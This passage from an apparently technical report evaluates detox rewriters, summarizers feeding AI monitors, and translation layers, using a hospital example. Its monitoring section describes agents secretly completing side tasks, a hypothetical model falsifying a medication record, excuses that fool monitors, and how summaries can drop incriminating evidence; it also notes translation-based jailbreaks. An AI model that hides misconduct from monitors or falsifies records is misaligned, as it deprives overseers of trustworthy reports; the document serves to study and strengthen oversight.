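Here λ sets how much weight cleanness gets. Increasing it from 1 to 5 raised the share of clean outputs from 92.9% to 96.0% and lowered similarity from 84.5 to 82.4. At 7, the share of clean outputs fell slightly. The researchers suggest that the classifier in the reward misses subtle toxicity that the test classifier detects.

For each post, GEM writes four candidates. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each candidate's reward and divides the difference by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes candidates with positive results more likely and the others less likely.

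Suppose two of the four candidates are rewrite A and two are rewrite B, all with a non-toxicity of 0.99, and λ is 5. With the similarities assumed earlier, each A scores 4.95 + 0.85 = 5.80 and each B scores 4.95 + 0.97 = 5.92. The average is 5.86 and the standard deviation is 0.06, so A gets −1 and B gets +1. The program would teach the rewriter to prefer B, which has the wrong time. Changing λ makes no difference, because all four candidates have the same non-toxicity. Because the program divides by the standard deviation, even a tiny advantage in similarity would give B the same +1 and A the same −1.

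The researchers used one embedding model in the reward and another in the test, which is better than using the same one for both. But embedding models share a weakness in handling small changes, and the evaluation in the table uses no human ratings of content. GEM's rewrites scored higher on similarity than human rewrites, 82.4 to 77.3, but this may only mean that people reword more.

The researchers also used similarity to filter the data before training. They dropped human rewrites whose similarity to the source was below 0.5, which removed 175 of 2,186 pairs. This filter removes careless rewrites, but also any faithful ones that use very different words.

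A hospital that trains its own rewriter should include claim checks in the reward, so that a rewrite gets no credit for removing abuse or danger if it omits or changes a required claim.

### Other safety rewriters

The TextDetox figures describe short posts that a system rewrites without anyone's approval. They don't measure how much content is lost in rephrasing suggestions, rewritten training data or revised model answers, so a team that uses one of these has to measure the loss itself.

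Some discussion platforms could suggest a politer wording and let the writer decide, which Protasov and colleagues prefer to automatic replacement. Writers know what their messages should say, so in principle they can catch errors. But the share of suggestions they accept doesn't measure how well meaning is preserved, since a nurse in a hurry may accept rewrite B without noticing the problem with the time. The team can measure this risk in a trial by planting changes in meaning in some suggestions and counting how many the writers catch. It should also run the claim check on accepted suggestions.

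A developer can also rewrite harmful documents before training a language model on them. People may never read the rewrites, and a mistake repeated across many documents could teach the model something false. Less toxic behavior after training shows only that the rewriting removed toxicity. To measure whether the content survived, the developer can check the claims in a sample of documents, then train two small models, one on the originals and one on the rewrites, and ask both about harmless facts from the documents. Anthropic's test with paraphrased reasoning used the same design.

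When a model revises its own unsafe answer, it has to remove some content and may improve the answer by adding some. Suppose the first answer to a question about cleaning a bathroom is "Open a window, put on gloves, then mix bleach with ammonia." A good revision is "Open a window, put on gloves and use bleach alone. Never mix it with ammonia, because the fumes are poisonous."

The revision keeps both required claims, about the window and the gloves, so coverage is 2/2. Support measured against the first answer is 2/5, because the advice to use bleach alone, the ban on mixing and the reason for the ban are new. The team should check additions against approved safety information as well as the first answer. A revision containing only "I can't help with that" is safe, but its coverage is 0/2.

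### A set of measures for the hospital

The hospital should report each measure separately, along with the share of messages that pass every required check. It can run the automatic measures on every message and the test with readers on a sample before launch and after each update.

The table assumes that each check works correctly. The comparison of numbers has to treat "40 units" and "40-unit" as equal.

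| Measure | What it is for | Rewrite A | Rewrite B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | Finds insults left in place | Passes | Passes |
| Judge's question about implied abuse or threats | Finds polite hate | Passes | Passes |
| Similarity to the source | Finds refusals, empty outputs and exact copies | Passes, with a lower score | Passes, with a higher score |
| Comparison of numbers, units and times | Finds altered figures cheaply | Passes | Fails: "6 pm" became "6 am" |
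| Coverage of required claims | Finds lost or altered content | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Support from the source | Finds added or altered content | 2/2 | 1/2 |
| Judge's list of differences | Explains a failure to the person who reviews it | Order became a request: allowed | Time changed: critical error |
| Readers asked whether they may give insulin at noon | Shows the effect on decisions | "No" | "Yes" from anyone who thinks the ban ended that morning |
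| TextDetox joint score | Compares systems in a competition | Lower | Higher |

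## Checking a summarizer that feeds a monitor

A rewriter should keep nearly everything in a message, but a summarizer has to discard most of what it reads. It does its job if a monitor reading the summary still reaches the right verdict. Monitors read summaries because some developers give outsiders a summary in place of a model's reasoning trace, and because some monitoring systems summarize long records themselves before judging them.

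### Who gets the trace and who gets a summary

*When the Chain Breaks* (Chen, Sritharan and colleagues, 2026) lists what seven developers disclosed in March 2026 in their chat interfaces and through their APIs (the connections that outside programs use). The table follows that list except for Anthropic's API, where it follows Anthropic's documentation.

| Developer | Through the API | In the chat interface |
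|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral | Raw trace | Raw trace |
| OpenAI, Google | Summary | Summary |
| Anthropic | Summary or nothing | Summary |
| xAI | Nothing | Summary |

Chen and colleagues list Anthropic's API as giving the raw trace, and *Beyond Training* (2026), whose entries date from May, lists a full-text mode. But according to Anthropic's documentation as of July 2026, the visible text is "never the raw chain of thought", and many models omit even the summary unless the customer asks for it. A researcher who relied on either list could have mistaken summaries for raw traces. Older studies of Claude may have used raw traces, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, according to *Differences in thinking across model versions*, a page from Amazon Web Services.

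The table's entry for Google is also less certain than it looks, because *Beyond Training* lists raw thinking text as available in one of Google's developer consoles, though with only medium confidence. For OpenAI, it matches the table and adds that the company reports how many tokens the hidden reasoning took, so a reader can at least tell how much the summary condensed it.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention two reasons for developers to withhold traces: competitors could train their own models on them, and traces sometimes contain dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. They recommend giving raw traces only to qualified outsiders, such as governments and accredited researchers. Several developers have already shared raw traces with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a pilot risk assessment.

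Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) found that the hidden traces contain more detail than the summaries developers display. Outsiders who have only the summary can't measure what it lost.

A measurement can also go out of date. AWS's *Extended thinking* warns that the summarizer's instructions may change. The same page says the first few lines of the displayed reasoning are more detailed than the rest, so someone who spot-checked only the openings would overestimate how complete the summaries are.

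### Monitors that summarize long activity

In the system that Sumers and colleagues built at Anthropic, the first layer of summaries records what the user wanted and what happened in the real world as a result. The second layer is a report on each user, including a level of harm that determines whether staff read it. The summarizer also has instructions to flag harmful behavior that isn't on its list, and it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the list didn't cover.

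*When Actions Go Off-Task* (2026) describes a monitor for computer-use agents, which are models that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. After each action, a summarizer describes what the agent did and how the screen changed. The monitor judges the next action using these descriptions instead of the earlier screenshots, so a mistake in one description can affect every later verdict.

The operators of such systems still have the original records, so they can run all the tests below. Outsiders who receive a developer's summaries need the developer's help to run them. They can practice on a model that gives raw traces, such as one of DeepSeek's, but the results would apply to their own summarizer, not the developer's.

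### Why an average score misses the evidence

Suppose the hospital uses a model to fill in medication records. It is 4 pm, the nurse's ban on insulin is still in force, and the form won't close without a dose. In the model's trace, 39 of the 40 sentences describe reading the chart and filling in fields. The other is "Nobody has given insulin yet, but the form needs a dose, so I'll enter 40 units at 6 pm."

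A summarizer condenses the trace to "The model read the patient's chart, noted the ban on insulin before 6 pm and completed the medication form." The trace backs all three claims, so support is 3/3. Of the trace's 40 sentences, 39 (97.5%) might fit under one of those claims. Yet the summary omits the only evidence that the model falsified a record.

According to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), models often write down what they are doing when they exploit flaws in their training, manipulate data or obey instructions planted by an attacker. The admission may appear only once in a long trace.

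*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined cases where a model's trace acknowledged the influence of a misleading hint. A monitor that read only the final answer would have missed 55.4% of them, and over 90% for two of the models. These figures can't be applied to summarizers, because an answer isn't a summary of the trace, but they show that a more polished text can easily lose such an admission and that the trace may be the only place to find it.

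### Three quantities to measure

A team should replace the average with three quantities. The first is the survival of incriminating content:

survival = (guilty traces whose summary keeps the decisive evidence) / (all guilty traces that contain such evidence)

People should mark the decisive sentence in the trace before they see the summary, because the summary may influence what they consider important. The summary can reword that sentence as long as it keeps the evidence. In the hospital's example, "The model recorded a dose that nobody had given" keeps the evidence, while "The model filled in the missing values" loses it.

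The second quantity is false suspicion:

added suspicion = (innocent traces whose summary suggests misconduct) / (all innocent traces)

A summary can make a model look more suspicious without inventing anything. Suppose the model writes, "I could enter 6 pm as the time, but that would be false, so I'll leave the form open." The summary "The model considered entering a false time" is true, but it omits that the model decided against it.

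The third quantity is the number of verdict flips, meaning traces for which the monitor gives one verdict when it reads the trace and another when it reads the summary. The team should count flips in each direction, separately for guilty and innocent traces. Flips show whether the differences measured by survival and added suspicion change the monitor's verdict.

### What METR's comparison shows

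In January 2026, METR published early results from a test in which an agent works on a main task while secretly completing a side task. One main task is to look up the number of votes in an Austrian election, and one side task is to install software with a known security hole. The monitor is given only the main task and estimates how likely it is that the agent was doing something else. METR set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 5% of the runs without a side task, then counted how often monitors flagged the runs in which the agent had completed a side task.

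| Agent | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning | Gain | What the monitor read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 52% | 80% | 28 points | Raw traces |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 72% | 78% | 6 points | Summaries |

METR originally reported a gain of over 50 points for GPT-5, and that figure still appears in the post's introduction. The table uses METR's corrections from July 2026.

The comparison can't isolate the effect of summarization, because no monitor read both a trace and a summary of the same run. METR considers it possible that summarizing removed most of the benefit of Claude's reasoning, but the two agents differ in other ways too. Claude may have written less about the side task in its trace, in which case even a perfect summary would have helped little.

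Monitors also caught Claude more often to begin with, leaving less room for improvement. Access to GPT-5's reasoning closed 28 of the 48 points between the initial catch rate and 100% (58%), while Claude's summaries closed 6 of 28 (21%). So having less room doesn't explain the whole difference. But the runs that monitors missed may have been unusually well hidden. METR also warns that the two sets of runs aren't directly comparable, because it included only runs in which the side task succeeded and the monitors could process the record, which left a different mix for each agent.

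The test was also small, with six main tasks and nine side tasks. Even with 120 innocent runs, only about six determine where a 5% threshold falls. METR's confidence intervals were about 50 points wide in the worst cases.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) provides stronger evidence that traces help. It defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behavior, such as whether the agent cheated. Across 13 evaluations, monitors that read the trace did far better in almost every setting than monitors that read only actions and final answers. But the other companies' models in the comparison all give full access to their traces, so the result doesn't show how well summaries would work.

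A fairer experiment would give the monitor three versions of the same runs: the actions alone, the actions with the raw trace, and the actions with a summary. Suppose it caught 52%, 80% and 70% of the runs. The share of the trace's benefit that the summary kept would be:

(70 − 52) / (80 − 52) = 18/28 = 64%

Davies and Bearman ask developers to report how well monitors perform when given actions alone, the trace alone, and both. Developers who show outsiders a summary could include that summary in the same test.

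### When summaries help the monitor

Layered summaries have done well in two studies. In one, Anthropic staff compared first-layer summaries with the original exchanges. They judged 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to decide whether harm had occurred. Both figures include summaries with minor flaws.

Whether 98% is good enough depends on the kind of misconduct. If a report combines 300 exchanges, about six of the summaries will lack something important. A click farm would still be obvious from the other 294, but a user who asked for help with one theft might be missed if that exchange is among the six.

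Sumers and colleagues found the second layer harder to measure. If a user's report seemed to show a violation, staff read the exchanges it cited and a random sample of the user's exchanges. Staff could identify false suspicion this way, but not how many guilty users had harmless-looking reports. To find those users, they would also have to read original exchanges from users whose reports raised no concern.

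Random samples rarely catch a single bad exchange. If one exchange out of 300 is harmful and staff read 20 at random, they have a 6.7% chance of seeing it. A better test is to plant a harmful exchange in a copy of a harmless user's record and check whether it is still there after each layer. If the first layer keeps 95% of planted exchanges and the second keeps 80% of those, only 76% reach the final reports, and the team would know to work on the second layer.

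In the other study, *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared detection with and without layered summaries. They gave agents 52 malicious tasks, such as disabling a firewall or deleting system logs. The ordinary monitor judged each step as it happened and flagged the task if any step looked malicious. A Claude 4 Sonnet monitor that could read the agent's reasoning caught 77% of the tasks given to a Claude 4 Sonnet agent. Layered summaries raised detection by up to 13% and helped this monitor more than an older one.

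This result could occur even if the summaries lost evidence. A summary of the whole task can reveal a pattern that no single step shows, which may matter more than the details it omits. A summary might also help by leaving out an agent's excuses. In one of the study's examples, an agent overloaded a computer's processor and then shut the machine down. One monitor saw only the commands and flagged them. Another also read the agent's reasoning and accepted the episode as a legitimate stress test.

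Tian and colleagues report the gain from summaries for only one agent and two monitors. Every task was malicious, so their detection rate doesn't reflect false alarms, and a monitor that flagged everything would have scored 100%.

### The paired verdict test

The most direct way to measure the effect of summarizing is to have the same monitor judge each trace and its summary in separate sessions. Suppose a team does this with 200 traces known to contain misconduct, and the monitor flags 170 of the traces and 150 of the summaries.

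| | Caught from the summary | Missed from the summary | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caught from the trace | 140 | 30 | 170 |
| Missed from the trace | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 150 | 50 | 200 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 40 traces on which the verdicts differ. If the monitor did equally well with either text, those 40 should split about evenly. The statistic measures how far they depart from an even split:

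(30 − 10)² / (30 + 10) = 400/40 = 10

When there is no real difference, the statistic exceeds 3.84 in about 5% of tests and reaches 10 in only about 0.2%, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The summaries lowered the catch rate by 10 percentage points, and the true loss probably lies between 4 and 16 points.

Pairing makes the test more sensitive. If the team had compared 200 traces with summaries of 200 different traces, the same catch rates of 85% and 75% would have given a comparable statistic of only 6.25, because some of the difference could have come from one set being harder.

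If the team tests the summarizer on misconduct that its monitor originally caught by reading traces, the monitor will appear to do almost perfectly with traces, and any summary will look worse. The misconduct should come from another source, such as side tasks that the team assigned to the agent, as in METR's test.

The statistic doesn't explain why the monitor missed the 30 cases. The team should check whether each of those summaries still contains the decisive evidence. If 24 don't, the summarizer needs work on those cases, while the monitor failed to act on the evidence it had in the other six.

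Monitors do fail in this way. In one of METR's runs, GPT-4o identified that an agent had downloaded and run a program that searches for security weaknesses, but classed this as possibly part of the main task. Li and colleagues found that a jury of three models unanimously accepted an invalid explanation of a software flaw, even though they had given it the code, the reasoning trace, the final answer and a correct reference answer.

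The monitor may have caught some of the 10 summary-only cases because the summary brought together clues scattered through the trace. Others may be due to random variation in the monitor's verdicts, which can be checked by running it several times on the same trace. Random changes tend to occur equally in both directions, so they wouldn't explain a split of 30 to 10.

The team should report how many cases the monitor caught only from the trace and how many it caught only from the summary, as well as the statistic. If there were 30 of each, the statistic would be zero even though 60 verdicts had changed. The 30 cases lost by using the summary might all involve falsified doses, while those gained might all be less serious.

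The team also needs innocent traces. Suppose that, out of 200, the monitor flags 8 from both the trace and the summary, 2 only from the trace, and 12 only from the summary. False alarms rise from 10 to 20, and the statistic is (12 − 2)²/14, or about 7.1. This summarizer hides some misconduct and makes innocent behavior look suspicious. For a fair comparison, the team should raise the threshold for summaries until the monitor flags only 10 innocent ones, then recount the misconduct it catches. The new count can't exceed 150 and will probably be lower.

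### Measuring what a summary retains

The paired test shows only how a summary affects the misconduct in the test set. Masked reconstruction measures how much of a record a summary retains, whether or not anyone has labeled the record. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SumOne*, used it to train a small model that summarizes an agent's earlier work, so that the agent can continue without rereading everything. The score comes from five steps:

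1. Divide the record into blocks of about 512 tokens.
2. Hide half of the blocks at random.
3. Give another model the visible blocks and the summary, and have it write out the hidden blocks.
4. Have a judge model score each attempt for recall, the share of the hidden content that it recovered, and precision, the share of the attempt that the hidden block supports.
5. Add recall and precision for each block, and average the sums.

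The result, Q, runs from 0 to 2. Precision matters because without it the model could raise its recall by guessing freely. During training, Zhang and colleagues also subtract a length penalty, since a summary that copied the whole record would otherwise get a nearly perfect score.

A model can often guess a hidden block from its neighbors. A team that wants to measure a summary should therefore repeat the third step without it and calculate the gain:

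gain = Q(with the summary) − Q(without the summary)

This gain is a rough stand-in for a quantity from information theory:

I = H(hidden blocks | visible blocks) − H(hidden blocks | visible blocks, summary)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the hidden blocks when a reader knows whatever follows the vertical bar. The more the summary reduces that uncertainty, the more of the blocks' content it has retained.

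Zhang and colleagues tested whether this score is a better training signal than a judge's overall opinion of the summary. They had agents search the web and repair software using summaries from each version of the model, and they also tested the summaries on questions about details from long conversations.

| What the agent or model had | Web search | Software repair | Questions about details |
|---|---|---|---|
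| Full record | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Summary, trained by reconstruction | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Summary, trained by a judge's opinion | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.36 |

Reconstruction gave better results in all three columns, probably because it checks whether specific content can be recovered. The summaries supported the agents' tasks almost as well as the full record, but the last column shows a large loss of 0.30 on questions about details. A monitor's work is more like answering those questions, because the evidence it needs may have been irrelevant to the agent's task.

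Q is an average, so it can stay high even when the summary loses a sentence. If 20 blocks are hidden and the summary loses everything about one of them, Q falls by at most 0.1. The team should always hide the blocks that contain known evidence and report their scores separately. For the medication record, the team should check whether the model can recover the false entry, because it could recover the other fields even if the summary had lost that one.

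Zhang and colleagues designed the method for agents' memory and trained it mostly on records of web searches and programming. They did not test whether Q predicts a monitor's verdicts. The score also depends on how capable the reconstructing model and the judge are, so a team comparing two summarizers should use the same model and judge for both.

### Stating which text the monitor read

A catch rate means little unless the reader knows what the monitor read. Li and colleagues distinguish four levels of access: the model's internal activity, the raw trace, a processed trace such as a summary, and the explanation that users see. They propose that every claim about oversight include a short statement of the property claimed, the level of access, and the exact text examined. The statement would also mark each step in the argument as tested and supported, tested and not supported, or assumed.

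The claimant's conclusion stands if tests support every necessary link, and doesn't if any link is unsupported. If some links are assumed and the rest are supported, the conclusion is conditional, and the statement should explain how to test the assumptions.

Li and colleagues did not test summaries themselves, but a team can add the step from trace to summary as one more link. For the invented results above, with the threshold unchanged, the statement might look like this:

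| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Property claimed | The monitor detects falsified medication records |
| Text examined | Summaries of raw traces, with the summarizer's version and the date |
| Summary to verdict | Supported: caught 150 of 200 guilty cases, flagged 20 of 200 innocent ones |
| Trace to summary | Unsupported: the monitor missed 30 cases that it caught from the trace, and gained 10 |
| Conclusion that stands | The monitor catches about 75% of cases like these from summaries |
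| Conclusion that doesn't stand | Summaries are as good as traces for this monitor |

An outsider who never saw the traces would have to record the link from trace to summary as "assumed". Any claim that the monitor would do as well with the traces themselves would then depend on that assumption.

Publishing the original beside the changed text lets readers compare the two themselves. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents whose traces had drifted from ordinary English. OpenAI printed "plain-language interpretations" next to the original passages. Without the originals, readers might not have known that the traces were hard to follow, or that someone had to interpret them.

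Monitoring systems can keep a similar connection automatically. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, group evidence from an agent's work into behaviors and link each piece to its source, so that a monitor can look up the original passage. These links make it easier to check what a summary includes, but they don't cover evidence the summarizer left out, so the team still has to search the full record for it.

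## Checking a translation layer

A translation layer has to pass on everything in a message, including the insults a rewriter removes and the details a summarizer leaves out. It is also hard to check, because the people who run it often can't read the source language. Suppose some of the hospital's staff write in Spanish, while the abuse classifier and the moderators who review its flags work in English.

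### How safety systems use translation

*X-Guard* (2025) describes a typical design. One module identifies the language of a text and sends English straight to a safety classifier. A second module translates everything else into English first. Attackers sometimes mix languages in one message to confuse a filter, so this module translates such messages piece by piece. Some systems also translate the model's English answer back into the user's language, which can introduce more errors.

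Developers add translation because safeguards built mainly on English work less well in other languages. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment that translated unsafe English prompts into languages with little training data. The share that got past a widely used model's safeguards rose from under 1% to 79%.

### How a translation misleads its reader

A translator can soften abuse, as when "idiota" becomes "silly man". It can also drop a "no", turning a prohibition into an instruction, or add a threat. *AskQE* (Ki, Duh and Carpuat, 2025) cites a 2017 newspaper report that Israel arrested a Palestinian man after Facebook translated his "good morning" as "attack them".

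Slang and code words lose their intended meaning when translated literally. In Spain, "camello" can mean a camel or a drug dealer. If someone on the ward writes "El camello viene a las 6" and the moderator reads "The camel is coming at 6", the moderator misses the warning. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) considers drift in meaning especially likely in dialects, in texts that mix languages, and in languages with complex word forms.

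A language model may also refuse to translate abuse, so the classifier receives only the refusal and lets the message through. *Translate, then Detect* found this problem with Llama 3.1 8B. Extra training on translation lowered the refusal rate in every language tested, and the retrained model refused none of the examples that people checked. Refusals are hard to detect automatically. In Levantine Arabic, only 40% of the outputs that a detector flagged were refusals. A hospital should send any refusal it finds to a moderator, because the original message is probably abusive.

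### Marking errors by hand

The standard way to grade a translation in detail is MQM, short for Multidimensional Quality Metrics, the system behind the severity grades in the hospital's specification. A professional translator works through these steps:

1. Read the source and the translation side by side.
2. Mark the exact words that contain each error.
3. Give each error a category, such as mistranslation or omission.
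4. Give it a severity.
5. Add up the penalties.

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which tests translation measures every year, generally deducts one point for a minor error and five for a major one. Suppose a nurse writes the insulin warning in Spanish and the system translates it:

- **Source:** "No le vuelvan a poner insulina a ese idiota antes de las 6 de la tarde, 40 unidades casi lo matan."
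- **Translation:** "Don't give that silly man insulin again before 6 am, 40 units nearly killed him."

For a moderator looking for medication errors, the wrong time is a major error and the softened insult is a minor one, so the score is −6. For a classifier that detects abuse, the severities are reversed, but the score is still −6. The team should set severities for each reader and keep the list of errors along with the total.

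WMT now uses a faster method, Error Span Annotation, for most languages. Annotators mark each error and its severity but not its category, then rate the whole translation from 0 to 100.

Human grades for the same translation vary a great deal. In *Hy-MT3* (2026), a report from the Chinese company Tencent on its translation models, ten professional annotators scored the same 651 translations from 0 to 100. The standard deviation of the ten scores for one translation averaged 15.6 points. A pair of model judges varied by only 3.3 points over ten runs, but consistent scores can still be wrong. When picking the better of two translations, the judges agreed with a standard set by experts 60% of the time, and the annotators averaged 55%.

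### Metrics trained on human ratings

Grading by hand is too slow for a live system, so researchers train models to predict the grades. COMET turns the source, the translation and a human reference translation into vectors, and a network trained on past ratings converts these into a score. MetricX-25 adapts Google's language model Gemma 3 to the same task. xCOMET also predicts which words are wrong and how serious each error is.

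A live chat has no reference translations, so translations have to be scored from the source alone, which is called quality estimation. CometKiwi was built for this, and versions of xCOMET and MetricX, or a prompted language model, can also do it.

The table compares these measures with human ratings in WMT's last two tests. The 2025 figures come from *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025), and *Hy-MT3* reproduces the official 2026 figures. The "systems" columns show how well a measure ranks whole translation systems. The "single texts" columns show how well it compares translations of one text, but the two years use different statistics for this, so only figures within a column are comparable. The measure chrF counts character sequences shared with the reference.

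| Measure | Needs a reference | Systems, 2025 | Single texts, 2025 | Systems, 2026 | Single texts, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted GPT-4.1 (2025), GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | No | 0.849 | 0.489 | 0.920 | 0.735 |
| chrF | Yes | 0.789 | 0.554 | 0.890 | 0.601 |
| COMET-22 | Yes | 0.709 | 0.539 | 0.862 | 0.610 |
| MetricX-25, reference version | Yes | 0.727 | 0.539 | – | – |
| xCOMET-XXL | Yes | – | – | 0.822 | 0.540 |
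| CometKiwi-22 | No | 0.526 | 0.484 | 0.724 | 0.426 |

In 2025, prompted models ranked systems well but judged single texts worse than a simple count of shared characters did. By 2026 they were best at both. This helps with checking translation layers, because prompted models need no reference translation. Hospitals that can't send patients' messages to an outside company can use open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, which can run on their own computers. *CompactQE*, by Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues, reports that these models give competitive scores and mark errors.

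Neither year's test included translation into English, the direction that most safety layers use. WMT26 (2026) lists 21 language pairs, all from English, Czech or Chinese into another language. The ranking of measures may well hold for Spanish into English, but a hospital has to check that itself.

A score of 0.8 may also mean different things in Spanish and in Tagalog. *XQ-MEval* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that aligns scores across languages. A simpler remedy is to choose a separate cutoff for each language, using translations that people have checked.

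### Finding the severe errors

A measure can track average quality well and still fail to detect a missing "no". Amrhein, Moghe and Guillou (2022) built an early test of this, *ACES*, with 68 kinds of accuracy error, from small character changes to errors that only someone with knowledge of the world would notice. For each source text, a measure has to score a good translation above an incorrect one. They concluded that measures should give more weight to the source and less to wording shared with the reference.

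WMT's 2021 competition tested how well systems detect critical errors. According to *INVAR-Agri* (2026), the best system's verdicts for English to German had a correlation of only 0.55 with the human labels. The same paper cites a test in which a strong quality-estimation model missed deleted negations and words replaced by their opposites.

Planted errors need special care when the subject is abuse. *SynCED-EnDe 2025* (2025) used GPT-4o to insert wrong numbers and reversed negations into German translations. Language models rarely produce openly toxic errors, so the paper created a separate group by adding slurs or dangerous instructions to neutral translations. A hospital also needs test cases with the opposite error, in which the source is abusive and the translation is mild.

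Chopra and colleagues prompted one family of models to look for toxicity, safety risks, names, negations and numbers that a translation had added, dropped or changed, and to report no error when in doubt. A safety team should instead tell the model to report an error when in doubt, because a missed threat usually does more harm than an unnecessary review.

In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) measured how many severe errors different checkers find. Three professional linguists independently marked errors in 600 English-to-Russian translations. The researchers used two of the linguists' markings as the standard and compared all the other checkers with it.

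| Checker | Share of severe errors found |
|---|---|
| WMT's own annotators | 26.6% |
| xCOMET-XXL | 33.5% |
| GPT-5.4 with a short MQM prompt | 45.0% |
| The third professional linguist | 65.3% |
| Three language models, with a model merging their findings | 82.0% |

The merged system costs about a twentieth as much as the linguists, and about 71% of the errors it labeled severe were severe by the linguists' standard. WMT's annotators followed a less detailed procedure, which partly explains their low figure. But measures trained on ratings like theirs may learn to miss the same errors.

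Popov and colleagues also found that definitions alone make a poor prompt. Adding a short example to each definition raised the share of severe errors the model found from 42% to 53%. Carefully agreed sample annotations helped further, but hastier ones made the model worse at marking errors than it was with no samples.

### Translating the translation back

Someone who can't read the target language may translate the output back and compare the result with the source. This can miss an error, because the back-translation may reverse it, and it can also introduce an error that wasn't in the output.

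| Step | Literal translation | Correct translation |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish source | "El camello viene a las 6." | "El camello viene a las 6." |
| English translation | "The camel is coming at 6." | "The dealer is coming at 6." |
| Back into Spanish | "El camello viene a las 6." | "El crupier viene a las 6." |

The literal translation, "camel", is useless to the moderator, but it translates back to "camello", so the two Spanish sentences match perfectly. The correct translation looks wrong because it comes back as "crupier", a casino dealer. Errors in word order, tone or names can also go unnoticed when both systems make matching mistakes. Using a different company's system to translate back reduces shared errors, but any competent translator would turn "camel" into "camello".

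A mismatch is therefore a reason to look at the translation, while a match is weak evidence that the translation is right.

### Asking questions about the translation

AskQE applies the question-and-answer method to back-translations. Ki and colleagues designed it for people who write in English and can't read the language of the translation, so it suits systems that translate an English answer for the user. It has five steps:

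1. A language model lists the facts in the source, and an entailment model removes any that don't follow from it.
2. Another model writes questions about those facts, a little over three per text on average.
3. A translation system turns the translation back into English.
4. The question-writing model answers each question twice, once from the source and once from the back-translation.
5. A program compares each pair of answers and averages the results.

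Suppose a hospital translates a nurse's English message into Spanish and "6 pm" becomes "6 de la mañana" (6 am). A reader who sees the answers about the time from both versions can spot the problem at once.

An average score can hide a change in meaning, such as "6 pm" becoming "6 am". F1 on shared words, a common way to compare answers, gives that pair 0.5 because they share one word of two. If two other questions get matching answers, the message averages 0.83. In Ki and colleagues' tests with planted errors, translations with one or two misspelled words averaged 0.815, and those with an altered meaning averaged 0.496. The message with the wrong time would score like one with a spelling mistake, so the team should show people the mismatched answers instead of the average.

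On real medical translations, the averages were much closer, at 0.736 for texts with only neutral remarks and 0.688 for those with critical errors. Ki and colleagues then simulated a person using each measure to accept or reject a translation. AskQE led to the right decision in 75.8% of cases, compared with 68.9% for a similarity score on back-translations and 63.8% for xCOMET.

That lead may be weak evidence that AskQE catches bad translations. A simpler rule, which rejected a translation only when about five answers differed, was right 74.2% of the time. Most texts had fewer than five questions, so this rule probably accepted nearly every translation. If so, about three-quarters of the translations were acceptable, and accepting them all would have been almost as accurate as using AskQE. Recall for the bad translations would be a more useful measure.

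Ki and colleagues expected that a good return translation would be unlikely to hide errors, but AskQE would miss the camel too, since "Who is coming at 6?" would have the same answer in both texts. They also found that AskQE has difficulty detecting changes in intensity, such as "small" becoming "very small", so it may miss threats that a safety layer has softened.

### Toxicity added and toxicity lost

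*No Language Left Behind* defines added toxicity as toxic content that appears in the translation but not in the source. It occurs when the system mistranslates a word or adds one with no basis in the source.

The first large measurement, *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale* (2022), translated 472,000 English sentences about groups of people into 164 languages. Between 0% and 5% of the translations contained added toxicity, depending on the language, and the highest rates were mostly in languages with little training data. In 84% of the languages studied, toxicity was linked to how much the translation drew on the source, which suggests that invented words caused part of the problem.

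In *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023) filtered out 25% to 95% of added toxicity during translation. A safety team should be careful with such filters because, if the detector misses abuse in the source, the filter may treat a faithful translation as added toxicity and remove evidence of the abuse.

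More recent systems add little. *Omnilingual MT* (2026) scored source and translation with a toxicity classifier and calculated the difference:

added toxicity = toxicity score of the translation − toxicity score of the source

It flagged fewer than 1.5% of translations in 207 languages, though the paper warns that the test sentences may not provoke the problem. Even a rate of 1% matters if only 1% of messages are abusive, because there would then be nearly as many false cases as real ones.

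The flag counts only increases in toxicity, so it can't detect lost toxicity, which was the more common error in Ropers and colleagues' tests. To measure lost toxicity, the hospital can collect messages that Spanish speakers consider abusive and have bilingual staff rate how abusive each source and its translation are on the same scale. The staff should rate the two versions on different days so that they don't copy their first rating.

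### Translating first or reading the original

A hospital could avoid translation by using a classifier that works directly on Spanish text. In *Translate, then Detect*, translating first beat classifiers trained on a different kind of text from the test in 13 of 16 comparisons. It beat classifiers trained on the same kind of text as the test in only three of seven languages.

The first result is also somewhat biased toward translation, because the researchers picked the best pipeline for each language after seeing the scores, and translation had more combinations to choose from. When they used the same multilingual classifier for both methods, translating first still did better in 12 of 16 languages.

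Translation's advantage over a multilingual classifier grew with translation quality and the amount of text available in the language. Translation therefore helps least in the languages where good classifiers are hardest to find. Prompting a model to judge the original text did not solve this, because Llama 3.1 8B judged more accurately from an English translation in six of seven low-resource languages.

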